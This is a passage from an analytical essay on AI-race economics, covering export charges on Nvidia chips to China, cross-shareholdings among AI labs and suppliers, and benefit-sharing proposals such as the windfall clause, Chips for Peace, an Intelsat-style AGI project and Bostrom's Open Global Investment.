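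Neither charge can have raised much at first. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of chips under the August 2025 licences, 15 per cent of which is $9 million. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. Sales later rose, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. A 25 per cent tariff on their full price would have raised $600 million. The true figure could be lower, since Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says the $2.4 billion may include chips other than the H200. It could be higher, because about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and the tariff would already have been due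 on any that had passed through the United States.

A charge on revenue takes a larger percentage of profit. In the quarter to July, Nvidia kept about 71 per cent of its computing and networking revenue as operating profit. If its Chinese sales were equally profitable, a 15 per cent charge on revenue would take 21 per cent of the profit, and a 25 per cent charge would take 35 per cent. Nvidia could not sell these chips in China without a licence, so the 35 per cent figure suggests that the government had a bargaining weight of about a third. But the government also accepted a security risk by allowing the sales, and nobody knows how it valued that risk, so its true weight could be much lower.

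The arrangement also needed the agreement of China's government, which has restricted imports of the H200 to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, but did not explain why. The sales had been only 2 per cent of its revenue that quarter, so it could easily afford to stop.

Washington was charging for relaxing a restriction, which is the opposite of paying for restraint. A government that earns money from chip exports has a reason to allow more of them, and that incentive could become a problem if it later had to enforce a limit on computing capacity.

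### Who owns part of whom

The largest suppliers of chips and computing capacity also own parts of the two leading laboratories.

| Holder | Interest in OpenAI | Interest in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% at the end of 2025 | Agreed to buy shares alongside the public offering |
| Amazon | Invested in March 2026 | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converts all its notes |
| Google | – | 13.7% |
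| Nvidia | Invested in March 2026 | Agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering |

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a Microsoft filing. Its stake is commonly valued at $135 billion, based on a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so the stake is probably worth much more now, even though the new shares diluted it.

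Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Amazon's and Google's stakes were then worth more than $300 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Amazon had made much of its investment in 2023 and 2024 through notes convertible into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Seven suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of similar shares at the offering price, which was between 16 and 40 times what Amazon paid. With many willing investors by 2026, Anthropic could charge its suppliers much more. But the early price also reflected a serious risk that the company would fail, so the price difference overstates how much its bargaining position improved.

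Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic do not give them control of the company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* explains that both hold non-voting shares, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a company belonging to the founders was expected to hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power. An AI leader could likewise offer a rival non-voting shares as a side payment without giving the rival a say in its decisions.

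### How a stake in a rival compensates its holder

A company that owns part of a rival recovers some of what it loses to that rival without negotiating a payment. Google is the clearest case, since it owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models.

Suppose the trailing developer in the earlier example already owned 13.7 per cent of the leader. An agreement that locks in the lead raises the leader's expected worth from 56 to 81.

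| | Racing | Agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing developer's own business | 14.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| Its 13.7% of the leader | 7.7 | 11.1 | +3.4 |
| Total | 21.7 | 20.1 | −1.6 |

The stake covers about two-thirds of the trailing developer's loss of 5, leaving 1.6 uncovered. The leader would need to pay only about 1.8 more to win the trailing developer's consent, instead of 5 without the stake. The payment must be slightly more than 1.6 because the trailing developer owns part of the company that is paying. With an existing stake of 20 per cent, the leader would not need to pay anything.

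A stake that the leader hands over as part of the agreement compensates the recipient more than an existing stake of the same size, because its whole value is new to the recipient. An existing stake compensates its holder only through the increase in the leader's value, since the holder would have owned it during a race as well. This is why a new stake of 6.2 per cent was enough in the earlier comparison of remedies.

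Microsoft's concessions to OpenAI illustrate the same effect. If Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, it recovers about a quarter of every dollar it gives up in revenue share through the value of its shares. On the $97 billion estimate, the cap's net cost to Microsoft is a little over $70 billion. Stakes like these can also produce large short-term gains, such as the $7.6 billion that Microsoft's OpenAI investment added to its net income in a single quarter.

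The drawback is that a company with a stake in its rival has less reason to compete. Suppose Google could spend 9 on discounts and win customers who would bring it a profit of 10, all of which Anthropic would lose. Without a stake, Google gains 1 and offers the discounts. With 13.7 per cent of Anthropic, it also loses 1.37 on its shares, for a net loss of 0.37, so it doesn't offer them. Google's lack of votes in Anthropic makes no difference, because the decision to offer discounts is its own. The same calculation would discourage Google from skipping safety tests to take Anthropic's customers, so it is hard to get this safety benefit without also weakening price competition.

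The effect on Google may be weak. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about 4 per cent of its parent company's market value, and the managers who run Gemini may care more about beating Claude than about the parent's investments. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, are not known to own shares in each other, so cross-ownership does not directly soften their rivalry. Their common shareholders might prefer them to compete less fiercely, but those shareholders also sell them chips and computing capacity. Nvidia gained $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the six months to July, compared with an operating profit of $122.9 billion, nearly all from selling chips and related equipment. A limit on training would have to raise the value of Nvidia's investments enormously to make up for lost orders.

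### Renting computing capacity from a rival

Developers also depend on competitors for chips and distribution. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models while selling AI of their own. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026). That total includes its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Microsoft did not list separately.

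A cloud provider that competes with its own customer can threaten to withhold computing capacity, which lowers the customer's disagreement payoff (what it would get if the two reached no deal). The threat is weaker when the customer has other providers, which is one reason for OpenAI to spread its business among Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The provider would also lose revenue by carrying out the threat, so one that earns billions from a competitor may hesitate to harm it.

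Some of these companies help others by guaranteeing their payments, which costs the guarantor nothing unless the other company fails to pay. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data centre site in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. OpenAI benefits from Nvidia's better credit, while Nvidia takes the risk that OpenAI cannot pay.

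Nvidia has a similar arrangement with smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. It has promised to rent up to $36 billion of their capacity, and its obligation shrinks as they find other customers. This in effect insures the cloud companies against idle chips, and in return Nvidia may receive a share of their revenue if business goes well.

Something similar might work in a pacing agreement. The leader could promise to rent any chips that a trailing developer couldn't use because of the limit, and use them to serve its own customers. That would cost less than a cash payment if the trailing developer found other uses for the chips. The agreement would have to bar the leader from training models with them, or the promise would increase its lead. A slowdown could leave Nvidia paying for unused capacity just as its orders fell.

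### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers also cooperate in some ways without paying each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. That year they and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside research on AI safety, which is far less than the stakes and leases described above.

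Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also use the Forum to exchange information about competitors that try to copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Warning the others about a suspicious customer takes almost no effort and may keep the recipient's most valuable product from being copied. All three also fear cheaper Chinese models, so they share an interest in making copying harder, even though the company with the best model has the most to protect.

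Such exchanges need no formula for dividing the gains, because each company benefits directly and none gives up sales to another member. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the same companies could agree on a slowdown. A wider agreement would need Chinese developers, and these exchanges, like export controls, leave those developers worse off if no agreement is reached. The exchanges may also make them less willing to trust the companies that shut them out.

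## Proposals for sharing gains from advanced AI

Winning the AI race could earn a company or country far more than today's revenue shares pay, and researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to share those gains. Most of these proposals would pay the public or countries with no frontier developer, and few offer much to a trailing developer that agrees to slow down.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors propose that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits become larger than any company has ever earned. The amount depends on the company's pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

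| Profit as a share of world output | Donation rate within this bracket | Donation on a profit of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | – |

The last column uses the proposal's example, set in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The company donates $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit.

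If world output is about $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until it made $120 billion a year, and the 20 per cent rate would begin at $1.2 trillion. Nvidia made more than $120 billion in six months of 2026. At that pace it would owe a little over $1 billion a year.

Money paid under the windfall clause would go to an independent distributor that spends it for the common good, so a trailing developer would not be compensated for falling behind. A company that signed would gain goodwill from its staff, customers and governments, and courts would enforce the contract. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American company law allows directors to sign because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise has a low expected cost. That argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so directors may find the clause hardest to sign when a windfall is likely enough for it to matter.

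In one variation, a company with a better chance of winning could pledge a smaller percentage, since it is more likely to have to pay. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance and the trailing developer 20 per cent, pledges of 10 and 40 per cent respectively would each have an expected cost of 8 per cent of the prize. The trailing developer could still reasonably call this unfair, since it would be pledging 40 per cent of any winnings while the leader pledged only 10 per cent.

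The clause might also make winning more attractive to executives if it let them direct an enormous charitable fund. One remedy suggested in the discussion of *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* is to let shareholders distribute the money in proportion to their holdings. But shareholders who already give to charity could count the windfall towards what they would have given anyway. A distributor outside the company's control seems better.

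No major AI company had committed to a windfall clause by the start of 2025, according to the resolution of the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). OpenAI had come closest, by capping its investors' returns and promising the excess to its non-profit parent. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) reported in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that OpenAI was planning to abandon the cap to attract investors, and that no other company in the AI supply chain had to give away profits above a threshold.

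### Equity for the public

More recent proposals would give shares to the public. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund", according to the commentary *Wind of change*. Altman later proposed that every leading American developer give 5 per cent of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Financial Times report, describes talks about the plan as early-stage and says it might need an act of Congress.

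OpenAI's contribution to the fund would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and Anthropic's more than $50 billion at the price of its public offering. Taking the same percentage from every company leaves their relative positions unchanged, so the fund would not compensate any of them for slowing down. Microsoft and Meta have shown little interest in government stakes, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

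Public ownership could also make a government less willing to limit AI development. *The Shareholder's Brake* argues that a state that owns part of an AI company may have to hold back the products that make its shares valuable. It contrasts this with owning a bank, which the state wants to be healthy whether it is acting as regulator or as shareholder. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* raises the same worry but points out that governments tax cigarettes and still control them tightly.

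A 5 per cent stake would probably change little, because the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. The conflict would be much sharper with the nearly 50 per cent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders has sought.

### Sharing between countries

Countries can share more than money. In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and her co-authors sort the options by what the recipient gets.

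| What is shared | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Chips, data, training methods, skilled staff | The recipient can build its own systems | It may become another competitor in the race |
| Access to AI systems | Cheaper subscriptions, paid connections for software, open models | The recipient avoids the cost of development | The provider can often cut off access |
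| Financial proceeds | Part of company profits or taxes, shares, a global fund | The recipient can spend the money on anything | Companies and voters may refuse to pay |

Sharing can discourage racing by making it less harmful to lose, as in the race models described earlier. But Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could have the opposite effect, because a country that was too far behind to race might then think it had a chance of winning. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although a country could still spend it on chips.

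GovAI's report does not recommend a single formula or say who should pay. For instance, it leaves open whether countries should get equal shares or shares based on population. It describes digital infrastructure for poorer countries as a low-risk start. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities. It focuses on the "Global Majority", the countries, mostly outside Europe and North America, where most people live.

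Governments already offer some benefits for strategic reasons. China promised poorer countries AI infrastructure, products and services in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and an American partnership pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries. Such offers may win diplomatic support, but they are not conditional on the recipient giving up a frontier AI programme, which most recipients do not have.

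### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI, and stopping outsiders from acquiring high-risk systems. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, the countries that gain most from AI would pay, but he gives no formula. He wants recipients to help shape the agreement from the start and to choose the benefits that suit them, such as subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. An intergovernmental body would set standards, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

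That threat is strong because, by O'Keefe's estimate, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. It is weaker against China, which is trying to build its own supply chain. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received.

The plan's compensation matches the burden of regulation poorly. A country without a frontier developer has little to regulate, so it would mainly be paid for giving up a possible future industry. American companies would face the heaviest regulation, and the United States would also be among the main payers. A trailing company in a member state would have to follow the rules without any guarantee of compensation.

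Sharing could also protect the leader's position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats securing the American lead as a use of benefit-sharing separate from O'Keefe's aim of drawing states into a safety coalition. A country recruited to help secure that lead might be paid for helping to restrict China, even if nobody slowed AI development.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed formula. It adapts the model of Intelsat, the satellite organisation described earlier, to a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

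The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained models above a set size without permission. Half of this last share would be divided equally among those countries and half by population.

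Suppose all 184 United Nations members that are not founders qualify, with a combined population of 7.4 billion, and the project makes $1 trillion in profit in a year.

| | Equal part | Population part | Total share | Amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (1.45 billion people) | 0.027% | 0.980% | 1.007% | $10.1 billion | $7 |
| Lesotho (2.3 million people) | 0.027% | 0.002% | 0.029% | $287 million | $125 |

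Lesotho's payment would be roughly an eighth of its current GDP, comparable to what it receives from its customs union. India would receive 35 times as much as Lesotho in total, but only a small fraction as much per person.

The investors would pay for these free shares, because they would provide all the capital but hold only 90 per cent of the equity. If all investors paid the same price per share, the United States would provide about 58 per cent of the capital for its 52 per cent of the equity. Countries in good standing would also get access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be excluded from AI-related trade.

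China would not be a founder, though the plan encourages it to join. Its free share would be about 0.98 per cent, slightly less than India's, even though China, unlike India, has frontier developers to restrain. In the earlier two-developer example, the trailing developer needed a 6.2 per cent stake to make up for a locked-in lead. China could buy more equity, but only the amount by which the equity's value exceeded its price would count as compensation.

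### Votes and switches

The United States could make most of the project's decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the requirement for the founders' consent.

That omission could remove the main check on American power. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent on sale, only the other 77 per cent would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of those votes. It could then make every major decision alone, including whether another country was in good standing and so entitled to its payments.

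Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

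The proposal does not make clear whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could threaten to stop a project worth trillions of dollars. If several founders had to agree, the switches would be harder to abuse but slower to use. Either way, they would protect the founders better than they would protect the countries that hold only free shares.

Forethought wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause when necessary, and it accepts that this would bring advanced AI sooner. Companies in member countries would have to stop their own large training runs unless the project approved them. One or more of these companies would win the contract to build the project's models. The others could buy equity but would not be paid for stopping.

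### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on the stock market instead of a new international body. Foreign governments and private investors, including those of rival states, could buy shares in the leading AI company. In one example, a single country could own up to 20 per cent of the company. Shares might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and those with more votes might be partly reserved for citizens of countries that accept an agreed framework for responsible AI.

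Existing property law would protect the investors. The host government would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke this promise.

Shares bought at a fair price provide insurance, but they are not a side payment. They can still help a trailing developer if it buys them before the price reflects the benefits of an agreement. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent stake costs 11.2 when the market expects the race to continue. An agreement that locks in the lead raises the stake's value by 5, which equals the trailing developer's loss from the agreement. If the market already expects the agreement, the stake costs 16.2 and the developer gains nothing from buying it.

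In one version of Bostrom's model, the leader pays trailing companies directly by buying them. At the slower pace in the example, any price from 14 to 34 would leave both developers better off than racing. But Bostrom also suggests that governments could restrict competitors' access to chips, which would lower the price they could demand. The government would also have to waive antitrust enforcement.

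Bostrom proposes the model tentatively and says the existing industry already partly resembles it. He accepts that the chance to invest would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. He thinks they might step back if racing became clearly and extremely dangerous.

### Who would benefit

| Proposal | Trailing company | Rival state with frontier AI | State without frontier AI |
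|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | No compensation | Possible donations | Possible donations |
| 5% equity fund | Gives up shares too | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chips for Peace | No payment specified | Benefits if it joins, export controls if not | Access, computing capacity or cash |
| Intelsat for AGI | May win the contract or buy equity | A small free share, and may buy more | A small free share and access |
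| Open Global Investment | May buy shares or sell itself to the leader | May buy shares | May buy shares if it can afford them |

The proposals most benefit states that could not have competed in the AI race. These states' support may make an agreement more legitimate and keep chips from reaching outsiders, but it does not replace the consent of a company or state that could overtake the leader.

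### Objections and replies

Benefit-sharing could entrench the leading state. Forethought presents this as a reason for the United States to join the project, which would give it a monopoly that it largely controls. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could impose new trade controls and then lift them in exchange for concessions. Countries that came to depend on the leading state's models would find it hard to refuse later demands. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* therefore calls for arrangements that do not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control.

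Forethought and Bostrom reply that the realistic alternative may be a project that one country owns entirely. This is a good answer for states that could never build frontier AI, because a small share is better than none. It is much less persuasive for China, which would be giving up its own programme. The free shares would also be safer if the leader could not vote to take them away.

Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and sharing a restricted model with more recipients creates more places from which someone could steal it. Dennis and her co-authors suggest providing access through the developer's own servers, monitoring how recipients use shared computing capacity, and supporting narrow applications in fields such as health and farming. These measures reduce misuse, but the provider can usually still withdraw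 the benefit, which brings back the commitment problem.

The poorest people may still get very little from Bostrom's model, because about a third of the world lacks reliable internet access and people with no savings cannot buy shares. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could invest for them, and that his model would still be less unequal than a US government project. He compares the two using Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them.

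That comparison shows how exclusive a national project would be, but it matters little to someone who owns nothing under either model. Forethought's free shares would go to that person's country, but the person might not benefit. Voluntary giving is a poor substitute, since only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

Market competition might spread the benefits without any agreement, as prices fall and free models improve. In early 2025, however, Dennis and her co-authors found that moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Lower prices would help users there but would not compensate anyone for giving up a frontier programme.

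Paying for restraint may also reward those who threaten to race. Forethought lists threats that could push the United States into a deal, including withholding chipmaking equipment, building a rival programme that cuts corners on safety, and selling model weights to China.

A formula based on population would not reward threats to build dangerous AI, because a country could not increase its share by starting a programme. But it would give China about the same as India, which is probably far too little to persuade China to stop its own programme. A formula that paid more to states with frontier programmes would come closer to compensating them for stopping, but it would also encourage other states to start programmes. Negotiators could limit that incentive by counting only programmes that existed before the talks began, much as the ozone fund set a cutoff date for factories.
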